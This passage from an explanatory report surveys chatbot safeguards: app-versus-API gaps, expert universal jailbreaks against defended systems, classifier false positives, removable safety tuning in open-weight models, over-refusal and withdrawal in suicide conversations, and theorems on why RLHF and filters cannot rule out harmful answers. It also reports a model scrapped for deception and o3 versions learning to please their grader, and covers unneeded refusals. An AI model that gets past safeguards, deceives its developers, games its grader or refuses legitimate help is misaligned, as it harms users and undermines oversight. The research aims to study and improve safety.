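This seems to contradict Cantor and colleagues, partly because the two teams compared different companies. Grok and Llama, which had some of the largest gaps in the table, were not among the apps that Transluce had special access to. For ChatGPT and Gemini together, Cantor and colleagues' figures show no benefit from the app. These chatbots gave direct responses to 62.9% of high-risk questions in the app and 63.1% through the API. For very-high-risk questions, the rates were 10.1% in the app and 8.0% through the API. Of the three companies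 that both teams covered, only Anthropic had a clearly more restrictive app.

The two teams also tested different kinds of messages. Cantor and colleagues sent single questions, most of which mentioned suicide outright and so were easy for a filter to recognise. Transluce's users had longer conversations and often revealed their condition indirectly. A filter that replaces a fact about lethality with a helpline number would do well on the first test, but it wouldn't stop a model from gradually agreeing with someone's delusions. The app also had less to improve in Transluce's test, since recent models almost never encouraged suicide even through the API.

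An older comparison, *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), found that a model can behave better or worse in the app than through the API. The study ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each with two models that OpenAI has since replaced. The simulated users believed conspiracy theories or had mania or psychosis, and research assistants pasted their messages into ChatGPT by hand. GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through the API as in the app, where it referred users to outside help 40 times as often. GPT-5 behaved slightly worse in the app. The small difference for GPT-5 may not mean much, and the large one for GPT-4o is harder to dismiss, since there were only 14 conversations for each combination of model and interface and the human graders agreed only moderately.

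Kirgis and colleagues also tested the same API endpoint twice, two months apart, and found that its behaviour had reversed. A company can change a model without renaming it, so a gap between the app and the API may open or close soon after a test.

A chatbot's app may run a different model from the one a tester expects. *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026) used adversarial prompts over several turns to try to draw harmful content out of four chatbots in 420 conversations. The requests covered six kinds of harm listed in a Canadian bill, including inducing a child to self-harm. ChatGPT produced the content in full in 62% of attempts through the API and 38% in the app. But the app mostly ran a smaller model than the one tested through the API, and sometimes a more powerful one, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the filters or the change of model had made the difference.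 The same problem may affect Cantor and colleagues' figures for ChatGPT.

Gemini's app failed in 67% of attempts in this audit, no better than the 62% through its API. Meta AI's app failed only 5% of the time, because a classifier blocked most requests before the model could answer. A small Claude model failed in 2% of attempts through the API, without the consumer app's extra protection. So a company can reach a low failure rate with a strong filter or with a well-tuned model. Steel and colleagues take these results as proof that the gap between companies comes from choice and not a technical limit. That is fair for the attacks they tried, but a more skilled attacker might have succeeded more often against Claude and Meta AI.

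### How long the safeguards last against experts

The UK government's AI Security Institute employs such attackers. They work with the leading companies, pose as people with bad intentions and look for a universal jailbreak, a technique that works across many harmful requests to the same system. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, they had found one for every system they had tested. Using these jailbreaks, they could get forbidden answers nearly as accurate as those of an equally capable model with no safeguards.

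The time needed to defeat safeguards had risen sharply, however. The institute compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological weapons. An expert needed 10 minutes to defeat the earlier system's safeguards and more than seven hours to defeat the later one's. The institute expects a novice would take far longer. It links the improvement to extra layers that several companies had added, including new kinds of safety training, real-time monitoring and faster repair of known weaknesses.

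The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* called this "a roughly 40-fold improvement". The effort needed did rise by about that much, but that doesn't mean the later system failed 40 times less often, and both systems failed by the worst-wording standard. The figure also comes from a single pair of systems, in one of the most heavily defended areas.

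Extra hours of work still help, because they deter casual attackers and give the company time to notice repeated attempts. But once someone has found a technique, they can share it, and the next attacker may need only minutes. The protection the seven hours provide therefore depends on how quickly the company finds and fixes the weakness.

Progress was also uneven. Some recent systems could still be defeated with basic, widely available techniques. Safeguards on requests unrelated to biological weapons were often much easier to defeat, and systems answered some malicious requests even when no special technique was used. The UK AI Security Institute suggests that harmful requests are easier to block when they have few innocent uses. If so, harmful requests about suicide or medicine would be harder to filter than those about biological weapons, because so many questions about suicide and medicine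 are legitimate.

The institute found little sign that more capable models resist attacks better. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks (R² = 0.097). The strength of the safeguards seemed to depend mostly on how much effort and money the company had put into them. The evidence for this is less direct, because it comes from what the institute saw during testing, not from spending figures. If the institute is right, safeguards won't improve automatically as models do, and companies will have to keep paying for them.

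### Classifiers for weapons content

Anthropic added a set of these layers in 2025 to prevent misuse involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its internal standard required protection against "persistent attempts to misuse" the model, according to its report on the safeguards. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes classifiers that are versions of Claude, each prompted or trained to detect one kind of violation. The company combines them with human review.

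A separate classifier has some advantages over further tuning of the chatbot. It has only one task, so its developers don't have to train the same parameters to be helpful as well. They can also replace it without retraining the chatbot. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes paying outsiders to find weaknesses, generating artificial examples similar to each successful attack, and training a new classifier on them. This fixes known weaknesses quickly, but an attacker may still find one unlike any of the examples.

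The main drawback of classifiers is that they block some harmless requests, as Anthropic acknowledges. A classifier typically gives each message or answer a score and blocks those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more dangerous requests but blocks more harmless ones. Because dangerous requests are rare, most of what even an accurate classifier blocks will be harmless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one message in 100,000 is a request for help with a weapon, and that a classifier catches 95% of these and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the rest. Out of 100 million messages, it would block 950 dangerous ones and about 100,000 harmless ones. Many of the harmless ones would probably come from students and researchers in biology and chemistry.

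Cantor and colleagues' results on suicide show that blocking can also withhold help. On two questions asking for advice for a person having suicidal thoughts, Grok gave advice in all 200 tries through the API but in none of the 200 in its app. The study counted an apology with a link to a support organisation as an indirect response. Grok's app also failed to answer 47% of the time when asked where to find good online resources for suicidal thoughts. The ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini apps answered all three questions directly at least 91% of the time, so this loss of help was avoidable. The restrictions on dangerous questions in Grok's app seem to have also applied to requests for help.

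Anthropic now considers its own misuse filters too weak for its next models. On 30 November 2026 it paused the general release of its most advanced new models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause will last until the company has better systems for flagging harmful use, according to WORLD's *Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models* (2026). Anthropic also announced a separate delay of at least six weeks to its next model, to work on safety and security. It may extend that delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

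Holding back a product costs money, so the pause is fairly good evidence that Anthropic doesn't think safety tuning alone can make a very capable model safe to release. But the pause doesn't show how often current filters fail, and it doesn't affect models that are already available or that competitors release. Anthropic's chief executive doesn't promise that the pause will lead to perfect safety, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that "we can never reduce risks to precisely zero", but that the right choices can make them very small.

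### Models with no product around them

All of these outer layers run on computers that the company controls. Someone who downloads an open-weight model runs it on their own machine, with no account to ban and no reviewer. They can add a filter, but they can also switch it off. Meta, for example, offers the Llama Guard filter alongside its Llama models and lets developers decide whether to use it.

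That leaves only the safety tuning, which the UK AI Security Institute says anyone can remove cheaply with basic techniques. Little protection may remain afterward: the two altered models in the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark complied with nearly all requests. The developer also can't fix a weakness in copies people have already downloaded. In the institute's tests, the safeguards on open-weight models failed about as quickly as those on the worst-defended commercial systems.

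Open-weight models also limit what strong safeguards on commercial products can achieve in the long run. In late 2025 the institute estimated that open models were four to eight months behind the leading closed ones. A filter that blocks dangerous help from the best commercial chatbot may therefore delay access to that help by less than a year. The institute still considers the delay useful because it gives governments and others time to prepare.

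A more lasting protection for open-weight models would be to leave dangerous knowledge out of them. The institute reports early evidence that removing certain harmful material from the training data can keep a model from learning a dangerous skill without harming its other abilities, though it is unclear how precisely this works. Filtering the data this way is more promising for biological weapons than for suicide or medicine, where a model needs to know which doses are dangerous to warn people.

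## What is lost when a chatbot refuses more often?

Like the classifiers for weapons content, a chatbot that refuses more often blocks more harmful requests but also turns away more people who have good reasons for asking. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the additional refusals prevent and how many of these people they turn away.

### One filter at three settings

Suppose a million people ask a chatbot about medicines, and 1,000 of them want to use the answer to hurt someone. The company can run its filter at a lenient, moderate or strict setting. All the numbers in the table are invented.

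| Setting | Share of harmful requests caught | Share of harmless requests blocked | Dangerous users stopped | Harmless users blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 70% | 0.1% | 700 | 999 |
| Moderate | 90% | 1% | 900 | 9,990 |
| Strict | 99% | 5% | 990 | 49,950 |

Even the lenient filter blocks more harmless users than dangerous ones, and the strict filter blocks about 50 harmless users for each dangerous one. The tradeoff is worst in the step from moderate to strict, which stops 90 more dangerous users but blocks 39,960 more harmless ones, or 444 harmless users for each additional dangerous one.

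That step is worth taking only if one dangerous answer does more harm than 444 wrong refusals. This is almost certainly true for help with a biological weapon, but it is much less clear for medicines, because chatbots give useful health information to people who can't see a doctor quickly. Some of the 444 refusals may be to parents asking whether a child has swallowed too much of something.

The table also treats dangerous users and the people hurt by refusals as different people, but with suicide they are often the same.

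### OLMo-2-32b and users who disclosed suicide risk

*Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) tested how OLMo-2-32b, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, responds as someone reveals more and more signs of suicide risk. The model is about as capable as GPT-4o mini. The researchers chose it partly because its training data are public, so others can look for the causes of its behaviour.

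In July 2025, 43 therapists and trainees in the United States played five fictional clients. Each client disclosed seven risk factors one at a time, such as hopelessness or a past suicide attempt, in an order that varied at random between clients. The participants put each disclosure in their own words and labelled the model's reply before writing the next message, which produced 829 labelled replies. They checked whether each reply did five things:

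- named the specific danger
- showed empathy
- encouraged the user to seek support
- gave a specific resource, such as a crisis line
- invited the user to keep talking about the problem

The model nearly always showed empathy and encouraged the user to seek support. It gave a specific resource in 41% of its replies but invited the user to keep talking in only 14%. These invitations became rarer as the conversation went on. When a user disclosed past self-harm without suicidal intent, the estimated chance of an invitation fell from about 5% on the first turn to 0.8% on the seventh.

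Judd and colleagues call this withdrawal, which is slightly too strong a word, because the model kept replying kindly and got better at naming the danger as the disclosures accumulated. Most replies also lacked an invitation from the start, so the decline worsened an existing weakness.

The study covers one model and five of the 5,040 possible orders of the seven disclosures, and only one participant labelled each reply. Its rates can't be applied to ChatGPT or Claude. Because therapists played the users, the study also can't show how a suicidal person would react.

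### Why clinicians count withdrawal as a harm

Clinicians don't regard silence about suicide as a safe default. Judd and colleagues cite research showing that asking about suicide in a clinical setting doesn't plant the idea and may make suicidal thoughts less likely. They also cite a review of nearly 50 years of trials, which found that treatments addressing suicide directly worked better than those that avoided it. People often tell a chatbot things they felt unable to tell anyone they know. If the chatbot then seems to pull away, they may conclude that the subject is shameful and stop looking for help.

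*Even GPT Can Reject Me* (Ni and Yang, 2025) uses the term "abrupt refusal secondary harm" for the damage from a sudden cut-off. Ni and Yang compare it to a therapist ending treatment without warning, which counts as abandonment under professional ethics. They base their argument on theory and users' accounts, including a post by someone whose emotional conversation ended with an automated safety warning. The harm is plausible, but they don't measure how often it happens or how serious it is.

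A good answer would do all five things on the therapists' list. Ni and Yang also want the chatbot to explain its limits plainly before a crisis arises, and to offer a choice of next steps, such as drafting a message to a friend or planning a call to a helpline. Such a reply can still withhold dangerous information, but it shouldn't make the user feel that the conversation is over because they told the truth.

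### When the user turns down a referral

Many current chatbots have nearly the opposite problem. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots, run in September 2026 through the API without system instructions. A simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then turned down every recommendation of outside help, up to ten times.

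Every chatbot recommended help at first, in 99.7% of first replies, but they differed widely in how long they kept doing so. Claude Opus 5.5 usually stopped after the user's first "no", while Gemini 3.7 Flash was nearly always still recommending help after the tenth. All but the three most persistent chatbots offered to keep talking in at least 82.5% of their replies after the user had turned down help. Chatbots that stopped recommending help sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. In all five cases where the team tested two versions of a chatbot, the newer one stopped sooner.

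How often a chatbot repeats a referral isn't a good measure of safety on its own. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept repeating its referral, but once the user changed the subject, it asked about the user's safety in only 0.7% of its replies. The Claude models rarely repeated the referral but asked about safety in nearly every reply until the subject changed. Suicide-prevention courses teach lay people a better approach, which is to find out why the person doesn't want help and work on that obstacle. The chatbots asked about obstacles in only 2% of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help.

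Nepal and colleagues don't claim to know how persistent a chatbot should be. Their simulated user also turned down help in the same words every time, whereas a real person might explain or waver. But all 17 chatbots would have scored nearly full marks on a test that checked only for an initial referral.

### Safe-completion training

OpenAI's safe-completion training, the method behind GPT-5's partial answers, is one attempt to avoid the trade-off between safety and helpfulness. Its earlier o3 model had learned to decide whether to refuse a request based mostly on the user's apparent intent. It gave a full technical answer to a question about igniting fireworks material, but refused to give the same information when the wording sounded slightly more suspicious.

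*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* describes how OpenAI moved the judgement from the request to the answer. The model first learns from examples to choose between a full answer, a general answer without dangerous details, and a refusal that offers alternatives. In reinforcement learning, graders then give each answer a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is

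r = h × s

An answer can count as helpful without doing what the user asked, for instance by explaining the risk and suggesting something safer. The table uses invented scores to show how the formula applies to a question with both innocent and dangerous uses.

| Answer | Helpfulness (h) | Safety (s) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dangerous instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
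| General explanation and safer alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| The same, with slightly too much detail | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |

Multiplying the scores gives a seriously unsafe answer zero, however useful it is. If OpenAI had added them instead, the dangerous instructions would have scored 1.0, almost as much as the bare refusal's 1.1. But as the last row shows, multiplying can also score an answer with a small violation above a fully safe one, if the violation makes the answer useful enough. The results therefore depend heavily on how strictly the grader treats borderline cases.

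OpenAI trained two models that differed only in their safety training, one with safe completion and one with refusal training, and tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The safe-completion model was safer on ambiguous requests and about equally safe on plainly harmless and plainly malicious ones. Outside reviewers compared the models' answers to 2,000 prompts without knowing which model wrote each one. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%, with the rest tied.

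The remaining failures were milder too. On 620 prompts related to dangerous biology, 14.7% of the unsafe answers from GPT-5's reasoning model had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% for o3. The two models differ in many other ways, so safe-completion training may not be the only cause.

This is good evidence that the method improves the trade-off for requests about crime, the largest group in the test, but weak evidence that it does so for suicide, which isn't among the topics OpenAI lists. Leaving out operational details also helps less when the danger depends on who is asking.

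The Center for Countering Digital Hate found signs of this problem soon after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. GPT-5 gave harmful content in 63 of 120 answers, according to Futurism, and agreed to write a fictional suicide note that GPT-4o had refused. MLex's *OpenAI's latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO's research says* (2025) reports that the center blamed safe-completion training. The test can't establish this cause, because the two products differed in much more than their safety training.

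OpenAI's own figures suggest that the first version of GPT-5 handled conversations about mental health badly. On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model after working with more than 170 mental health experts. The share of answers that passed OpenAI's automated safety check rose from 27% to 93% in difficult test conversations about mental health, and from 81% to 89% for requests for self-harm instructions. OpenAI has since replaced these models.

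### PsychoSafe's supportive refusals

In *PSYCHOSAFE*, Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) designed supportive refusals with four parts: a kind but clear "no", a short step to calm the situation or help the person cope, a referral, and a supportive closing. They drew on methods such as psychological first aid and wrote versions for suicide and self-harm, drugs, weapons, violence and sexual crimes.

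They tried two ways of getting Qwen 3.5 27B, an open-weight model, to answer like this, using either a long set of system instructions or fine-tuning (further training) on about 7,000 examples. An automated judge scored 500 answers on refusal, use of psychological methods, referral and relevance. The instructions raised the average score from 71.9 to 92.0 out of 100, and the share of answers with a referral rose from 65% to 95%.

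The trade-off appeared again when the team used XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests that look dangerous and 200 similar requests that are unsafe.

| Version of the model | Harmless requests refused | Unsafe requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.2% | 59.0% |
| With PsychoSafe instructions | 24.0% | 78.5% |
| Fine-tuned on PsychoSafe examples | 3.6% | 17.0% |

The instructions made the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless, while fine-tuning made it refuse fewer of both, so neither version improved on one kind of request without doing worse on the other. XSTest's prompts are deliberately tricky, so neither version's rate of wrong refusals applies to ordinary conversations.

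The fine-tuned model's 17% is puzzling, because the same model complied with none of the 403 unsafe requests in another test, SORRY-Bench. Barmina and colleagues think it treated the unsafe XSTest requests as outside the five areas it was trained on. But SORRY-Bench also includes requests outside those areas. The two tests used different judges, which may explain part of the gap.

Fine-tuning also made answers less relevant. The model sometimes treated a factual question as a crisis, or answered a victim of violence as if they were planning violence. Its training set had only 14 hand-written responses, reused across thousands of requests, so it learned how to word a supportive refusal better than when to give one. The study scored single replies and didn't test whether anyone felt better or sought help after reading them.

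### Training without "I can't help with that"

The standard opening of a refusal may cause some over-refusal. Safety training examples usually begin with a sentence such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" and then explain why. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained small models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, either with or without that opening sentence.

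With both the sentence and the explanation, Llama-3.1-8B answered 39% of XSTest's harmless requests. For example, it refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. When Kim and Kim removed the sentence and kept the explanation, the model answered 71%. When the explanation also named what was wrong with the particular request, it answered 80%.

Safety declined slightly, with compliance with harmful requests rising from 2% on each of two test sets with the original examples to 4% and 5% with the most specific explanations. Kim and Kim describe safety as comparable, which is fair for most chatbot uses, but for requests about weapons, doubling a low failure rate could outweigh a large gain in helpfulness.

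In another experiment, Kim and Kim added the sentence only to training examples whose request contained a chosen word, such as "money". The resulting model answered 36% of harmless questions containing that word, compared with 60% for the model trained on explanations alone. It had learned to associate the word with the refusal, whatever the question meant. This fits the earlier finding that safety tuning can act mainly on the first few words of an answer.

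The main experiments used models with only 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the effect may be smaller in leading chatbots, which train on far more varied examples. *ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a more cautious approach. It tries to preserve the model's decisions about what to refuse, while adjusting the model's activations so that refusals include an explanation and constructive alternatives.

### A referral and harmful content in the same answer

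Partial answers give a model more ways to help, but the model may also offer a warning or support and still provide the harmful content. Transluce found recent models urging a user to seek support while still writing the suicide note they had asked for. Safe-completion training can't be the original cause of such mixed answers, because they were reported the day before GPT-5 came out. AP News' *New study sheds light on ChatGPT's alarming interactions with teens* (2025) reports that ChatGPT typically warned researchers posing as vulnerable teenagers and then gave them detailed, personalised plans for drug use, extreme diets or self-injury.

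Mixed answers also occur in biology. *RefusalBench* (2026) describes answers that acknowledge the risk of a request and then give practical procedures. Some contain a full protocol with a disclaimer, while others redirect the user to harmless information. A refusal rate doesn't distinguish between these, though the first kind could be dangerous and the second is what a developer wants. The study doesn't establish how much the dangerous answers would help an attacker.

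Safe-completion training could encourage answers that mix warnings with harmful advice if the grader raises the safety score for warnings. Suppose a harmful answer has a helpfulness score of 0.9 and should get 0 for safety, but the grader gives it 0.5 because it starts by expressing concern and listing a crisis line. Its reward would be 0.45, compared with 0.10 for a bare refusal in the earlier example. A safe general answer would still get a higher reward, 0.60. But on a request where no useful safe answer exists, training would push the model towards the harmful answer.

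*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) gives separate scores for whether an answer legitimises the harmful aim and whether it provides material help. Discouraging words therefore don't cancel out harmful assistance.

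## Can penalising bad answers guarantee safety?

Penalising bad answers cannot guarantee that a chatbot will never give a harmful one. It can make harmful answers thousands of times rarer, but the standard training method leaves some chance of every answer the model could already give. Whether that chance is acceptable depends on how small it is, how well anyone can measure it and how much harm one failure would do.

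### Russell's "Good dog!" and "Bad dog!"

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a leading AI textbook, has a well-known version of this objection. In 2023 he told CNN that reinforcement learning from human feedback is "just a technical term for saying, 'Good dog!' and 'Bad dog!'" His argument has four steps:

1. Pretraining on trillions of words produces a model with no constraints on its behaviour, which will, for example, give advice on making chemical weapons.
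2. When the model gives a bad answer, people mark it down, and training slightly adjusts the model's connections. The developer then hopes that it won't happen again.
3. Nobody understands how the connections produce answers, either before or after the adjustment.
4. The training therefore makes bad answers rarer without ruling them out, and nobody can show that the model is safe.

In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, Russell told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that without RLHF, ChatGPT would be prone to giving improper medical advice, telling people how to commit suicide and helping with bioweapons. He said RLHF reduces the frequency of such answers, "although not to zero".

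Russell used the dog comparison again at the DLD conference in Munich, in the session *How Not to Destroy the World with AI* (2026). Koch, a journalist who works for the conference's host, summarises his view of the training as "alarmingly porous" in the column *Germansplaining*. Russell cited transcripts in which a chatbot had information that a child was suicidal and offered the child company instead of suggesting a therapist.

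By October 2026, OpenAI had scrapped the model it planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra because tests showed that it was deceptive and otherwise misaligned, according to The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026) reports that Russell responded with a broader claim, that a machine perfectly aligned with people, which knows exactly what they want, is unattainable. That claim is about the goals of powerful systems, and it could be true even if chatbots stopped giving dangerous advice. The scrapped model is also mixed evidence, since OpenAI's training failed but its tests caught the problem before release.

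Step 4 combines the claim that the failure rate stays above zero with the claim that nobody can show a model is safe. The first follows from the mathematics of the training objective. The second is too strong if "safe" means a low failure rate, because tests can put an upper bound on that rate for messages like the ones tested.

### What the best possible training would do

The RLHF objective rewards high-scoring answers and subtracts a penalty, scaled by β, for moving away from the starting model. It has an exact solution, which Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, a study from Apple, use to work out how much any training method could achieve:

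π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y to message x, π(y|x) is the probability after the best possible training, and r(x, y) is the reward. Z(x) scales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

The exponential of a finite number is always greater than zero, so any answer that started with some probability keeps some. This happens because training penalises moving away from the starting model, and removing the last trace of an answer would increase that penalty by more than it would increase the reward.

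Suppose the starting model gives a harmful answer to a particular message 20% of the time, the reward model scores that answer 5 points below the harmless ones, and β is 0.5. Training multiplies the odds of the harmful answer by e⁻¹⁰, or about 1/22,000. The odds were 1 to 4, so the probability falls to about 1 in 88,000. If a million people sent that message each week, about 11 of them would still get the harmful answer.

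The table shows how often the tuned model would give the same harmful answer. The developer could lower that rate by reducing β, but only if the reward model gives that answer a low score.

| Reward model's score for the harmful answer | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points below the harmless answers | 1 in 88,000 | 1 in 1.9 billion |
| 1 point below | 3.3% | 0.5% |
| Equal | 20% | 20% |
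| 1 point above | 65% | 93% |

If the reward model misreads the message and scores both kinds of answer equally, training doesn't make the harmful answer any less common. If it scores the harmful answer slightly higher, training makes that answer much more common, especially when β is small. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove more generally that the gap between training on a perfect reward and training on an imperfect one grows exponentially with the size of the error and with 1/β.

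A few misread messages can therefore account for most failures. Suppose the reward model scored safe and harmful answers equally on one dangerous message in 1,000, and scored the safe answer 5 points higher on the rest. With β at 0.5, the overall failure rate would be about 1 in 4,700, and about 95% of the failures would come from the misread messages. Penalising recognised harm more heavily would barely change the overall rate.

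Developers can reduce these errors by averaging several reward models. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that as the number of models grows, the result approaches that of a perfect reward, if the errors are unbiased and so cancel out. Errors that the models share don't cancel, and reward models trained on the same comparisons would probably all misread a request in a form absent from those comparisons.

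Comparing two answers can also hide how bad both are. An answer that opens with a refusal and then gives malicious instructions may beat one that gives the instructions straight away, though it is still unsafe. This is one reason Monteiro Paes and colleagues measure the reward itself instead of how often an answer wins.

Real training doesn't reach the theoretical optimum. On a safety task and a summarisation task, three widely used training methods gained much less reward than the best possible model would at the same distance from the starting model. The 1 in 88,000 figure therefore illustrates the formula and is not a forecast for any chatbot. Generating several answers and keeping the one with the highest score came close to the optimum, but it requires more computation for every reply.

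A developer could also set β to zero, in which case the formula would no longer apply and the best policy would be to give only the highest-scoring answer. The harmful answer could then have a probability of zero on messages the reward model scores correctly. But on any message where the reward model scored the harmful answer highest, the chatbot would give that answer every time.

### Failures too rare to correct

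The formula describes training that has run until the model can improve no further. In practice, a model learns from the answers it generates, which seldom include rare failures. If a message has a 1 in 88,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, 10,000 practice answers to it have only an 11% chance of including at least one.

A simple model shows how this slows training down. Suppose the harmful answer comes up with probability p, and each time it does, training lowers p by a small fraction k of its value. The average fall per practice answer is then kp², and after t practice answers

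p(t) ≈ 1 / (kt + 1/p₀)

where p₀ is the probability at the start. Once t is large, this is close to 1/(kt), so getting the failure rate ten times lower takes about ten times as much training in total. The rate keeps falling but never reaches zero.

One remedy is to search for failures instead of waiting for them. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried this in 2022 to stop a story-writing AI from including violence, whatever the prompt. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, Redwood had to find and penalise about 6,000 bad responses to halve the failure rate, and skilled people could still get the AI to write violent scenes.

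Redwood's own paper, *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler and colleagues, 2022), describes the improvement more precisely. Redwood trained a classifier to block story continuations in which someone gets hurt. Training it on its failures roughly doubled the time contractors needed to find another, from 13 to 26 minutes with a software tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. The halving therefore refers to failures found per hour of searching, not to the share of ordinary stories that contained violence.

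Astral Codex Ten guessed that another 6,000 examples might halve the failure rate again, but that the rate might never reach zero. If every further 6,000 examples halved it, going from one failure in 100 to one in 100 million would take about 20 halvings, or 120,000 examples. A large company could easily afford to train on that many, but finding them would be harder. A random search for 6,000 failures takes about 600,000 answers when the failure rate is one in 100, and six billion when it is one in a million. The guess also depends on fixes for known failures continuing to fix similar ones that nobody has found.

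Defences have since improved greatly on a comparable measure. By 2025 the UK AI Security Institute's experts needed hours instead of minutes to defeat the strongest safeguards against biological misuse, but they still succeeded.

### Wolf and colleagues' impossibility theorem

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) prove in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, under certain assumptions, no model that keeps any tendency to misbehave can be safe against every prompt. Stronger methods than Redwood's might therefore also fall short.

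They describe the model's output as a mixture of two components:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

In the theorem, the model is a weighted mix of a well-behaved component and an ill-behaved one. Every sentence has a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and sentences from the ill-behaved component average γ or lower, where γ is negative. According to the theorem, if the ill-behaved component has any weight at all before a prompt is written, some prompt will bring the model's average score down to γ, or as close to it as anyone likes.

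A prompt can do this because a language model bases each new sentence on the text so far. Text that is more typical of P₋ than of P₊ shifts weight towards P₋. If each such sentence typically multiplies the odds by e^δ, then after n sentences

odds of P₋ ≈ α/(1 − α) × e^(nδ)

Suppose δ is 1, a value chosen only for illustration. If α is one in a million, the ill-behaved component reaches even odds after about 14 sentences. If better training cuts α to one in a trillion, it takes about 28 sentences. In this example, a millionfold improvement in the model's ordinary behaviour only doubles the length of the prompt needed to reach even odds.

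With some extra assumptions, Wolf and colleagues prove that protective instructions placed before the conversation give only limited protection, and that a user can get harmful answers through a series of short messages. They also prove that generating several answers and choosing the best-behaved one doesn't guarantee safety.

Any probability distribution can be split into two components, so that step assumes little. The stronger assumption is that the components stay distinguishable, meaning that each new sentence typical of P₋ shifts the weight by at least some minimum amount on average. Wolf and colleagues tested parts of their framework on Meta's LLaMA models and found that prompts built by the method in their proof made the models misbehave. Those models date from 2023, and today's chatbots have had far more safety training.

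The assumption could fail for a chatbot that treats the user's messages as somebody else's words. A hostile message then wouldn't be evidence of how the chatbot itself behaves, so it would be equally likely under both components and wouldn't shift weight between them. Current models probably do this only partly. Salmani and Lewis found that replies got worse as conversations went on, which is consistent with the theorem but also with other explanations. But some of the chatbots that Weilnhammer and colleagues tested got worse and then recovered, which a steady shift towards P₋ wouldn't produce.

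Deployed products differ from the theorem's model in other ways. Companies limit the length of conversations, filter messages and ban users, and any of these could stop an attack that would otherwise succeed. The theorem also assumes that each sentence has a fixed score. That assumption is reasonable for instructions to build a weapon, but the same sentence about a medicine may be right for one patient and dangerous for another.

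The theorem is a good reason not to expect penalties alone to meet the worst-wording standard. It doesn't give a failure rate for any product or show how hard a working prompt would be to find. It also doesn't apply to behaviour that the model can't produce at all, and this exception matters for what developers do next.

### Ball and colleagues on filters

Wolf and colleagues' theorem applies to the model rather than to any separate filters a company adds, but filters have limits too. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some language models no efficient input filter can work, because an attacker can easily write harmful prompts that the filter can't distinguish from innocent ones. They also describe a setting in which filtering the model's output would take an infeasible amount of computation.

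The result for input filters depends on the filter having less computing power than the model. The attacker disguises the request so that reading it takes more computation than the filter can do, but no more than the model can.

The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, meaning problems that can be set quickly but can't be solved without a long sequence of steps, even with many computers working in parallel. Nobody has proved that any puzzle has this property. The best-known candidate involves repeatedly squaring a number and, each time, keeping only the remainder after dividing by a large number whose prime factors are secret. Anyone who found the factors could take a shortcut, and a large enough quantum computer could find them. If that happened and no other puzzle could replace this one, the theorem would lose its support, but that wouldn't show that filters work.

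For deployed chatbots, the more important assumption is that the filter is weaker than the model. This is often true, since a filter has to check every message and companies want to keep it cheap. A company could use a filter as powerful as the model, but it would cost much more. The theorem shows only that vulnerable models exist, not that ChatGPT or Claude is one of them. It also covers only filters outside the model, so a detector that reads the model's activations, like the one Zhao and colleagues built, might still work.

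The result matters mostly for requests about weapons, where an attacker may have the skill and patience to disguise what they are asking. A suicidal teenager or a patient asking about a rash won't hide the question in a cryptographic puzzle.

### Training a model to please its grader

Penalties come from a grader, so a model may learn to avoid whatever the grader penalises instead of learning to avoid harm. These two behaviours differ only where the grader is wrong, so the problem is hard to detect in ordinary tests.

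In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI found a way to separate the two. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run. They taught each version that its grader rewarded one behaviour and that its users or developers wanted another, then checked which it chose. Later versions more often chose the behaviour they had been taught the grader rewarded.

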